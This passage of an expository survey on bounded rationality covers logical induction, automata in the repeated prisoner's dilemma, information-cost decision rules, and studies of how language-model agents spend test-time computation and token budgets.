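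This condition forces the price for distant digits towards 10 cents if no efficient method predicts them better. It also makes prices reflect patterns before the proofs are available. If a program's output always lies in a certain range, a logical inductor eventually assigns high probability to each output falling in that range, often long before anyone could run the program to check. In the limit, its probabilities are logically consistent.

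Some sentences can never be proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction handles bets on them by valuing a trader's shares in every assignment of truth values that basic logic still allows. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents. One of them must be true, so the pair is worth $1 even without a proof. The two prices must therefore approach a total of $1.

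Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by combining more and more traders into one large trader and finding prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so such prices can exist even for sentences about the market itself. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If its price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and therefore underpriced, while at 60 cents it is false and overpriced. When traders' orders change gradually with the price, their trading pushes it towards 50 cents.

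The same sentence shows why a logical inductor cannot run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader could calculate each day's price in advance, buy if the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, and gain about 50 cents a day once the bets were settled. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as computable but "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees take effect slowly. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the computation the market needs, but the market would also miss more patterns.

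### From prices to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. An agent could use these probabilities to estimate the reward from each action and take the action with the highest estimate, but it would never find out what reward the other actions would have given. An estimate that was too low could stop the agent from ever trying a good action.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore test methods of choosing instead of beliefs about untaken actions. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of the reward it will receive. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

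- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the gamble described earlier, consider the hypothesis that always recommends the certain reward and promises 1/2. The reward is always at least that much, so the agent can estimate less than 1/2 only a finite number of times. Its estimates must also be accurate or too low on average, so it must earn at least 1/2 on average. The gamble always pays 0 when the agent takes it, so the agent has to choose the certain reward almost every time. It learns this without working out what it would have earned by choosing differently.

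Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the action, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose money, and none can bid more than it owns. Each also receives a small allowance, so that even a hypothesis with a bad record is eventually tested again.

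If each hypothesis takes time of order $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent needs time of order $g(t)q(t)$, where $q$ can grow as slowly as the designer likes. No agent that meets the conditions can run in time of order $g(t)$ if it keeps facing real choices and its estimates are not already at the maximum.

The method optimizes only the current round's reward, so it does not plan ahead. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, but the theorem also allows many other outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast their approach with bounded optimality, which leaves the difficult choice to the designer. They give a general recipe for building their agents, but these agents behave reasonably only in the limit.

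### Do guarantees in the limit say anything about finite time?

By itself, the logical induction criterion does not restrict behaviour over any fixed period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every sentence at random for a billion days and still meet the criterion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for particular tasks.

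Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis number $i$ an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose the first hypothesis always earns the 0.4 it promises, the tenth can earn 0.6, and all the others promise nothing. The tenth must save more than 0.4 before it can win an auction. Its total allowance after $N$ rounds is about $(\ln N + 0.58)/100$, so the agent would not try the better option for about 10<sup>17</sup> rounds, or about 4,000 years at a million rounds per second.

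An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$ also meets the conditions of the theorem and shortens the wait to about 430 rounds, but this faster allowance makes the agent's estimates less reliable at first. The total by which the estimates exceed the rewards is at most the total allowance given out. After 430 rounds, this limits the average excess to about 0.15 per round, compared with about 0.03 for the slower allowance.

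Both agents satisfy the same theorem, but at one round per second, one finds the better option within minutes and the other would need billions of years. The wait also depends on where the useful hypothesis appears in the list. With the faster allowance, moving it from tenth to thousandth place raises the wait from about 430 rounds to about 40 billion.

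## What should count as the cost of thinking?

Thinking uses memory and energy as well as time. Theorists make different predictions about the same task depending on which resources they count as costs, and some of the sharpest differences appear in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

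If both players know that the game lasts 100 rounds, standard game theory predicts that they will defect in every round. They defect in round 100 because no rounds follow it. Their choices in round 99 therefore can't affect what happens in round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate.

### A limit on memory

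A finite automaton is a simple model of a program with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's move determines the next state. For example, the grim trigger strategy needs two states. It cooperates in the first, and if the opponent ever defects, it moves permanently to the second, where it defects.

The only way to do better against grim trigger than by cooperating for all 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round. An automaton needs 100 states to do this, because if it returned to an earlier state while the opponent kept cooperating, it would repeat the same moves and never reach the defection. If both players are limited to automata with between 2 and 99 states, neither can improve on grim trigger, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium.

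Abraham Neyman proved a stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Neyman explains in his survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the players' automata can have far more states than there are rounds. For any whole number $k$, if the number of rounds $T$ is large enough and both automata have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, there is an equilibrium with payoffs within $1/k$ of full cooperation. If a million rounds is enough for $k = 3$, each automaton can have between 100 and 10<sup>18</sup> states.

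In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published similar results for many other two-player games. Only the smaller automaton needs a limit, and that limit can grow at any rate slower than exponential in the number of rounds. If both limits exceed a certain exponential function of the number of rounds, the players defect in every round again. Extra memory can therefore leave both players worse off. This cannot happen to a single agent in bounded optimality, because a larger machine that still runs all the old programs never has a lower best score.

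When memory is the limited resource, a player in a long game of Matching Pennies against an automaton with $n$ states gains almost nothing from extra memory unless it has exponentially more than its opponent. With well over $2^n$ states, the player can keep guessing the opponent's pattern until a guess works, and then win every round.

These results may not describe real cooperation very well. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that the players usually cooperate only because they have to follow a pattern of moves so complex that it fills their memory, and a little noise would destroy that pattern.

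### A price for each state

A fixed limit on the number of states lets a player keep an unused punishment state without losing points. If each state instead deducts points, the player does better by dropping any state it doesn't use. Two grim-trigger automata cooperate forever and never reach their punishment states. Either player could switch to a one-state automaton that always cooperates, which would earn the same points from the game with a smaller deduction, so the pair is not an equilibrium for any positive deduction per state.

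In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied players who care first about their average payoff and only then about using an automaton with fewer states. He found that the players cannot end up cooperating if each player's automaton must remain the best choice at every stage of the game.

Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, study an infinitely repeated game in which each player's utility is its average payoff minus $\lambda$ for each state of its automaton. They calculate how large $\lambda$ can be before cooperation fails. To keep the punishment in use, both automata begin with a kind of password, defecting for $N$ rounds, and then cooperate forever. A wrong move sends the automaton back to the start of the password.

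With $N = 2$, each automaton has three states and earns $3 - 3\lambda$. A one-state automaton that always defects against it earns 1, 1 and 5 in a repeating cycle, for a utility of $7/3 - \lambda$. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if $\lambda$ is at most 1/3. For a password of length $N$ the highest price is

$$\frac{2N-2}{N(N+1)}$$

which is greatest at $N = 2$ and $N = 3$, where it equals 1/3. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other pair of automata can sustain cooperation at a higher price.

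Cooperation fails completely if players can replace their automata during the game, because the password states are useless once the password is over. Another arrangement survives. The players take turns defecting, so that each gets 5 and 0 alternately and averages 2.5. This takes two states, and both are in constant use. The table shows the highest price per state at which each arrangement is an equilibrium with these payoffs:

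| Arrangement | Players choose once, at the start | Players can switch at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 1/3 | None above zero |
| Taking turns, with two-state automata | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual defection | Any price | Any price |

A price on states thus favours taking turns over steady cooperation, even though steady cooperation earns more points.

Small changes in how complexity is penalised alter the prediction again. Muhammad and Joseph recount that Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1990 that if players also count the transitions between states as part of an automaton's complexity, they defect in every round. By contrast, Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved that if players are penalised for using memory but can randomise, every outcome that is possible without the penalty becomes possible again.

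### Paying for what a program uses

If each state of an automaton adds to its cost, the cost reflects everything the automaton could do. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead base the cost on what a program does when it runs, such as how long it takes or how much memory it uses on a particular input.

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. As an automaton it has two states, but it uses only one when it plays against itself. If each state carries a charge, a player does better by dropping the unused one, so tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), the program receives the opponent's last move as input and needs no memory. An opponent can gain against it only by defecting in the last round, which requires counting the rounds. Suppose utility is the average payoff minus a fixed charge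 for memory. Defecting in the last of 100 rounds adds 2/100 = 0.02 to the average, so counting is not worthwhile if the charge exceeds 0.02. For any positive charge, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough.

In a game where computation has a cost, there may be no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass's example is rock-paper-scissors with a cost for randomising. A player randomises only between moves that do equally well, so it could avoid the cost by always playing one of them. But if neither player randomises, at least one could win by switching moves. By contrast, a bounded-optimal program always exists for a single agent in a fixed environment.

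### Paying to depart from a default

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) measures the cost of a decision by how far the agent's choice departs from what it would have done by default. The calculation does not include the machine the agent runs on.

One way to define the cost of thinking is to start with the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities and make three assumptions. The cost depends only on the probability of what remains, a less probable result costs more, and the costs of successive steps add up. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one must then cost as much as halving the options three times. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions, so reaching a result of probability $p$ costs $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$, where $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between information and utility.

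Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the agent chooses option $x$ by default and $p(x)$ the probability after it has thought. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The first term is expected utility. The second charges for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default, which is the average of $\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$ over the agent's choices. To find the best $p$, define

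$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

Solving this for $U(x)$ and substituting the result turns the agent's objective into

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The divergence vanishes when $p = p^*$, so the agent should choose according to $p^*$, and its net value is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$.

Suppose two actions have utilities 1 and 0, the default is to pick either with equal probability, and $\beta = 2$. The agent then chooses the better action with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. The expected utility is 0.88 and the information costs 0.16, which leaves a net value of 0.72. Always choosing the better action would cost 0.35 and leave 0.65, while keeping to the default would cost nothing and leave 0.50. The agent approaches perfect rationality as $\beta$ grows and its default as $\beta$ falls to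 zero.

This rule predicts that an agent makes more mistakes when they matter less. If the better action were worth only 0.1 more than the other, the agent would choose it 55% of the time. The rule also predicts that habits persist. If the agent chose the better action only 10% of the time by default, it would still choose the worse one more than half the time, even with the full difference of 1 between them.

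Ortega and Braun suggest that $\beta$ acts like a number of samples. The agent draws options at random until its resources run out, then takes the best one it has found. It never reasons about its own limits, so there is no regress. They prove that choosing by sampling and choosing by the rule with $\beta$ become exponentially close as the number of samples grows, but this is weak support, because both become nearly certain to pick the best option. With a few samples they can differ greatly. Three random draws find the better of two actions 87.5% of the time, whether it is better by 1 or by 0.1. The rule with $\beta = 2$ picks the better action 88% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

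### Few bits, much work

The information cost may have little to do with the time or memory an agent uses. Ortega and Braun leave the connection to future work.

Baryshnikov and Onaran (2026), in *Efficiency-Complexity Tradeoff and Constrained Percolation*, use a similar measure for finding routes. An agent that considers $N$ routes needs about $\log_2 N$ bits to specify one of them. In their simplest example, every step takes a random time that averages 1. With two options at each step instead of one, the best route takes an average of about 0.23 per step, and with four it takes about 0.10.

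Two problems with the same number of routes can differ greatly in how hard it is to find the best one. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps with two options at each. There are about 10<sup>15</sup> routes, so specifying one takes 50 bits, whether or not the routes overlap. If the steps lead north or east on a street grid, many routes share the same streets. The agent can work out the fastest route to each junction from the fastest routes to the junctions just before it, which means looking at only 2,550 stretches of street. If the routes branch like a tree and never meet again, there are about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> stretches, and the agent cannot use this shortcut.

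*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) considers an agent that knows exactly how a signal is produced but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. A regulator reading the result of a drug trial might be in this position. Unless one action is best in every state, no polynomial-time method always makes the best choice, even if there are only two possible signals. In the proof, what the signal means depends on whether a logical formula is true for more than half of its possible assignments. An agent that always chose correctly could therefore answer such questions, which complexity theorists believe is intractable.

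If an agent must do well after every signal, settling for a nearly best choice does not make its problem tractable. Liu proves that guaranteeing a better result than the agent would get by ignoring the signal is intractable, assuming P ≠ NP. If the agent can accept a small chance of failure and the number of possible signals is not too large, it can get close to the best choice efficiently by simulating the process many times. The mismatch between bits and time is therefore greatest for agents that need a guarantee after every signal.

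### Grasp

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, measures information and computation separately. Let $w_r(\lambda, q)$ be the least work with which a system in state $r$ can reach performance level $q$, given at most $\lambda$ bits of outside information about the task. Work is a count of the operations the system performs, and the state includes everything it has stored. Sunehag defines three quantities from this function:

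- The system's grasp is the set of performance levels it can reach with each amount of work, for a fixed $\lambda$.
- The work-bounded complexity of a level is the smallest $\lambda$ that lets the system reach it within a given amount of work.
- The depth of a level is the least work needed when $\lambda$ is the length of the shortest program that produces an acceptable answer, plus a small margin.

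Suppose a system must find the one 20-bit string that passes a test, and it tries strings in order. If the right string comes last, the system needs 1,048,576 tries. A 10-bit hint reduces this to 1,024, and a 20-bit hint reduces it to one. Each bit of outside information halves the work. The string is deep for this system because it has a short description, "the string that passes this test", but takes many tries to find from that description alone.

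Grasp does not always rank one system above another. For example, one chess program may play better than another when both have a second per move, but worse when both have an hour. Depth is harder to measure, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program.

Grasp can also improve when a system keeps the results of earlier work. Sunehag gives the example of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 otherwise. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when it and the cell 1,024 places to its right started with different values. A program that stores this rule only has to scan along the row and compare two cells.

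Finding and keeping such a rule also takes work. If a stored result takes 400 units of work to produce and 2 per task to maintain, and it saves 10 units per task, the work saved equals the work spent after 50 tasks. A theory that counts only the work done on the current decision cannot explain why an agent would do the initial work.

Sunehag uses the same reasoning to set a test for recursive self-improvement. A system must help build a successor that is better at improving systems. The successor must need less work for a similar improvement, or achieve a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue with each generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench does not by itself show that later agents needed less work for the next gain, so it is not enough to pass the test. Progress can also speed up without recursive self-improvement, for instance when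 more people and machines work in parallel.

One of Sunehag's theorems shows that a test can stay difficult for a given system at every level. The theorem takes a system and its starting state, a margin, and a computable list of work thresholds $T_1 < T_2 < \dots$ that grows without limit. It assumes that an algorithm can list all the runs that finish within any given limits on input and work. Under these conditions, there is a single test with levels $q_1, q_2, \dots$ in which level $q_k$ has depth greater than $T_k$ for every $k$. Level $q_k$ accepts only answers that the system cannot give within $T_k$ units of work from an input of the permitted length. Some of those answers have short descriptions, whose length grows only in proportion to $\log k$. The theorem does not guarantee that the answers are useful for anything else.

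### Where do the costs come from?

A designer can look up a computer's speed and memory, but nobody has a similar specification for a human mind, so theorists can choose costs that fit what people do.

If we can choose the default freely, Ortega and Braun's rule can reproduce any pattern of choices, however foolish. If a person chooses among some options with probabilities $p(x)$, then for any utilities $U(x)$ and any $\beta$, a default proportional to $p(x)\,e^{-\beta U(x)}$ makes the rule give exactly those probabilities.

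With a fixed default and $\beta$, the rule can be wrong. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. If the default treats the car, the red bus and the blue bus equally, the rule predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, even though the new paint gives them no reason to drive less. Ortega and Braun answer this standard criticism by pointing out that new options may change the default or $\beta$. A default of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus gives a sensible prediction, but we chose that default because we already knew the answer.

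A better test is to estimate the costs in one situation and use them to predict choices in another. If a person chooses the better action 88% of the time when it is worth 1 more, the rule gives $\beta = 2$. It then predicts that they will choose the better action 73% of the time when the difference is 0.5, as long as the default stays the same.

In *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, Musslick and Masís ask what the limits on human thinking are and why they exist. The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, yet people cannot follow two conversations at once. Meta-analyses have not supported some psychologists' proposal that thinking uses up a limited supply of energy.

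Musslick and Masís favour a learning-based explanation for the limit on doing two things at once. Tasks that share neural representations interfere with each other, but sharing also makes new tasks faster to learn. A separate language area for each ear might let a person follow two conversations at once, but that person would probably learn the language more slowly. The limit may therefore result from sharing representations to speed up learning.

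On this view a person can change the limits by practising. If $B_t$ stands for the limits at time $t$, $c_t$ for the person's thinking and $E$ for the environment, then

$$B_{t+1} = L(c_t, B_t, E)$$

where $L$ describes the effect of learning. Russell and Subramanian's definition takes the machine as given, but someone who practises the piano gives up time now to have a better machine later.

This explanation can be tested without estimating a cost from people's choices, because it predicts that two tasks should interfere when they share representations and that the interference should weaken as training separates those representations. Musslick and Masís cite brain-imaging studies that support this. But the best balance between shared and separate representations also depends on how often people need to learn something new and how often they need to do two things at once, and a theorist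 who picks those frequencies after seeing the behaviour has as much freedom as one who picks the costs.

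## Do language-model agents spend computation as the theory recommends?

Computation is easier to measure in a language model than in a person, because we can count the tokens the model produces, and developers charge for each one. A model that answers immediately uses very little computation. It can use more by reasoning in writing before it answers, making several attempts and choosing among them, searching through partial solutions, or calling tools to run code and read files. All of this is test-time computation, which is the computation a trained model uses to perform a task.

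### When should a model stop?

Deciding how much computation to use is a stopping problem. The state is everything the model has read and written so far. At each point the model can reason further, make another attempt, call a tool, or stop and answer. As in other metareasoning problems, it should stop when no further computation is worth the resources it would use.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. A working program is worth 1 and each attempt costs 0.05. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, then after $n$ failures the next attempt has a chance of $1/(n+2)$ of succeeding. Its value is

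$$\frac{1}{n+2} - 0.05$$

which falls to zero after 18 failures, so the model should then give up. Looking one step ahead is enough in this case, because each failure makes the next attempt less promising.

Under this rule, a task with a 90% success rate takes about one attempt on average, one with a 20% rate takes about five, and an impossible task takes 18. But a model that knew in advance that its success rate was 2% would not try, because an attempt would not be worth the computation. The best amount of effort rises with difficulty up to a point and then drops to zero.

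Writing more on harder problems is weak evidence that a model metareasons well, because a model that ignored how much computation it used and kept going until it had an answer would do the same. A stronger test compares the model's allocation of computation with the best possible one, or checks whether the model abandons a hopeless problem to save tokens for a more promising one.

### Do models adapt to the problem?

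Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave models a puzzle with 3 to 16 variables, each either 0 or 1. Each trial listed the value of every variable and an output. Two of the variables determined the output by a logical rule, and the model had to identify the pair. It could check one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that didn't fit.

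How well elimination works depends on the rule. With 16 variables, there are 120 possible pairs. Suppose eight variables are 1 and eight are 0 in some trial. An output of 1 leaves 28 pairs if the rule requires both variables to be 1, but 64 if it requires them to differ (XOR).

Hu and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models on 3,000 puzzles and used another language model to classify their strategies. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and moved towards elimination as the number grew. On XOR and its opposite, the DeepSeek models switched less often and the Qwen models hardly switched at all. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was almost always right. Its answers grew longer with the number of variables and trials, and were longest for XOR and its opposite.

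Developers had not trained these models to save computation, so Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge without any reward for it. Their results show that the models' strategies depend on the problem. But Hu and colleagues did not calculate how much work each strategy would have taken, so we cannot tell whether the models switched at the right point. Longer puzzles also take longer to check, even for a solver that makes no attempt to save computation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the reasoning may instead reflect limits on how well a model keeps track of intermediate results. The theory describes a design that engineers had reached by other means, and the evidence shows that the models adapt, but not that their use of computation is near-optimal.

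### Thinking past the right answer

Models can also think for too long. According to *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), reasoning models often reach the correct answer, keep reasoning, and then abandon it. Stopping at the best moment would greatly improve their results. Shorter reasoning did not reduce these changes from right to wrong. The errors came mostly from drifting logic or reinterpreting an image, and rarely from arithmetic.

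A model can be right to keep reasoning even if it changes some correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly using 1,000 tokens on each. With another 1,000 tokens per question, it corrects eight wrong answers but changes five right ones to wrong, for a total of 73. Someone who already knew the answers would stop early on those five questions and score 78, but the model can't tell which five they are. If three more correct answers are worth the extra tokens, the model should continue. The gain from perfect stopping is therefore an upper limit on what better metareasoning could achieve.

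The average effect of extra tokens is closer to what the theory requires. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of additional reasoning shrinks substantially as the budget grows, and that the best length depends on the difficulty of the problem. Stopping at a moderate budget saved a significant amount of computation with comparable accuracy, which is evidence that the higher budgets used too much.

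Leaving aside the computation used, more thinking never makes the expected result worse for an agent that weighs its evidence correctly, because the agent can always keep its earlier answer. If a model's average accuracy falls with more thinking, the model is drawing bad conclusions from its own reasoning. A better stopping rule would reduce the loss of accuracy but would not correct the reasoning.

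### Effort compared with the least needed

Agents that write software also spend tokens on reading files and running tests. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe an agent that had to replace one icon on a home page with another already used there. It spent several minutes rereading the project before changing two lines. They measure this kind of waste by

$$\frac{C_{\text{actual}} - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}$$

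where the cost $C$ combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read, and $C_{\min}$ is the cost of the cheapest reliable way to do the task. An agent that spends five times the minimum scores 4.

Yin and Feng's main benchmark has 121 simulated editing tasks, and the minimum resources needed for each are known. The competing policies were written by hand, and none used a language model. One policy read every file before acting. Its average score was 12.9, meaning it used almost 14 times the minimum. Another estimated how much of the project the task involved, made the smallest plausible edit, and looked further only if a check failed. The idea came from power-grid calculations, which start with a rough estimate and refine it. This policy's average score was 0.55, or about one and a half times the minimum. Both policies completed every task. The results show how much a bad policy could waste,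 but they don't measure waste by real agents.

Yin and Feng therefore also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on five edits to a real software library with ten files. They ran each edit three times under each of three instructions.

| Instruction | Files read per task | Tokens per task | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 2.0 | 98,611 | 80% |
| Alternate reasoning and action | 2.0 | 83,878 | 100% |
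| Estimate, act, then expand if necessary | 1.7 | 80,503 | 93% |

Even when told to read everything, GPT-4o opened only two files on average. The third instruction used 18% fewer tokens than the first but only 4% fewer than the second, a difference too small to mean much with 15 runs each. For one edit, the necessary files contained about 10,000 tokens and the model used between 76,000 and 116,000. This comparison exaggerates the waste, because the model's total includes every prompt and reply, not just the files.

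Current models can still do too much on small tasks. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra may run broader tests than a small coding task requires, and suggests instructions to prevent this.

### One budget for many questions

An exam is a harder test of metareasoning, because effort spent on one question leaves less for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth, skip questions, and answer in any order.

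Dividing a token budget among questions resembles the problem of dividing time among tasks, which Conitzer and Sandholm proved hard. A natural rule is to start with the questions worth the most points per token. Under this rule, a 10-point question that takes 1,000 tokens comes before a 12-point question that takes 6,000.

The models mostly worked through the questions from top to bottom. The table shows how the number of tokens spent on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and points, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

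| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models used more computation on harder questions, so a test of that alone would have counted in their favour. But this relationship weakened as the exams got longer and the budget tighter, which is when good allocation matters most.

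To test whether the models chose the right questions, Fan and colleagues also gave them each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They ranked the questions by points per token used, counting wrong answers as zero. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on overlapped 59% with the highest-ranked ones, the same as random choice would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of all tokens went to questions the model had failed even with the larger budget.

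This ranking uses token counts and outcomes that are available only after a model has attempted a question, so even an ideal agent would make some poor choices. But the points were visible from the start, and they had little effect on the models' choices.

When an exam's easiest questions came first and had the most points, working from top to bottom was nearly optimal. When the same exam began with its hardest and least valuable questions, two recent models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, still largely worked from top to bottom, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average.

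In 20-question exams, an instruction to plan the budget raised the share of questions that five smaller models seriously attempted from 40% to 54%. It spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions. All seven models scored lower on these exams, by an average of 5 points, than when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget. Answering separately also removes any confusion between questions, so budgeting may not explain the whole gap.

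This is good evidence that these models do not spend a shared budget anywhere near optimally. The experiment did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may do better.

One possible explanation is that agent software usually lacks a layer that monitors progress and regulates effort across the whole run, as *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) argues. Many agents review their own answers, but this usually changes only the answer under review. The paper also cites evidence that a model's confidence is related to whether it is correct, but that models often fail to act on that information. Upreti and colleagues propose ways to measure these abilities but have not yet tested them.

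### Training with the value of computation

In 2024, researchers used the theory itself to train language models. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, gave each piece of written reasoning $z$ the reward

$$R = \log \pi(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$ after reading the question $x$, $\pi(y \mid z, x)$ is the probability after it has also written $z$, $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens in $z$, and $\gamma$ is the price per token. This follows the formula for the value of computation, an improvement minus a cost.

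Suppose each token reduces the reward by 0.01 and the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.2. Reasoning that takes 100 tokens and raises the probability to 0.8 gets a reward of ln 4 − 1 ≈ 0.39. Reasoning that takes 50 tokens and raises it to 0.6 gets ln 3 − 0.5 ≈ 0.60, so training favours the shorter reasoning.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained the model in five rounds. In each round, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for every question, and they trained it on the pieces with above-average rewards. The questions covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the method with STaR, which trains a model on any reasoning that leads to the correct answer, whatever its length. "Easy" questions in the table are those that the original model could answer without reasoning.

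| Model and method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 128 | 195 |
| Llama 3B, value of computation | 50.1% | 171 | 72 | 145 |
| Llama 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 130 | 202 |
| Llama 8B, value of computation | 63.5% | 146 | 89 | 139 |

The new reward cut the number of tokens by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger, with no loss of accuracy. On a test with unfamiliar subjects, both models used about a third fewer tokens. The smaller model scored 2.5 points higher than with STaR, which is within the margin of error. The larger one scored 3.8 points lower, which is slightly outside the margin, so its shorter reasoning may have reduced its accuracy on these subjects.

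*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) cites this work as evidence that training with the value of computation can make a model adapt its effort to the task. The smaller model's results support this, since its reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36% with either method, so the new reward shortened its reasoning without making it adapt more to difficulty.

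The reward also differs from the theory because it uses the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. Raising that probability from 1% to 10% increases the reward as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, although the second improvement produces ten times as many additional correct answers. Even a model that maximised this reward might therefore use too much computation on questions it would probably still get wrong. De Sabbata and colleagues did not compare their models with an optimal policy, so their results show that the models saved computation and adapted somewhat to difficulty, but not that their use of computation was near-optimal.

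### Learning when to skip

A later method, *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to share one token budget among several questions. It treats this as a knapsack problem in which the model must take the questions in a fixed order without knowing how many tokens each will need. Before each question, the model either skips it or predicts whether the solution will need fewer than 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more. During training, correct answers were rewarded only if the number of tokens used fell in the predicted range.

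They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on sets of three mathematics questions, with the harder ones first. With 512 tokens for all three questions, training raised its average score from 0.15 correct answers to 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters, scored 0.49 without this training. The trained small model scored 1.08 when the easy questions came first, so putting the harder ones first lowered its score by 14%, compared with 73% before training. This is a large improvement, but the 14% is measured against the model's own score with the easy questions first, which may be well below the best possible.

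The experiment also tested how much the explicit predictions contributed. With 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, a version trained only to answer correctly scored 1.19, slightly better than the full method's 1.12. With 512 tokens, that version scored only 0.68. The explicit predictions therefore helped only when the budget was tighter than in training.

### Routers and effort settings

Engineers can send each task to either a small or a large model instead of training one model to adjust how much computation it uses. Suppose the small model uses 1 unit of computation per task and solves 80% of tasks, while the large one uses 10 units. If a reliable test detects the small model's failures, trying it first and passing on only the failures uses 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units on average. Without such a test, a router has to estimate each task's difficulty from the request.

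Routers can also set how much effort a single model puts into reasoning. Yin and Feng report that one such system, Ares, sets the effort level for each step an agent takes and uses up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. This shows that the original agent used more tokens than it needed, but not how close Ares comes to the minimum.

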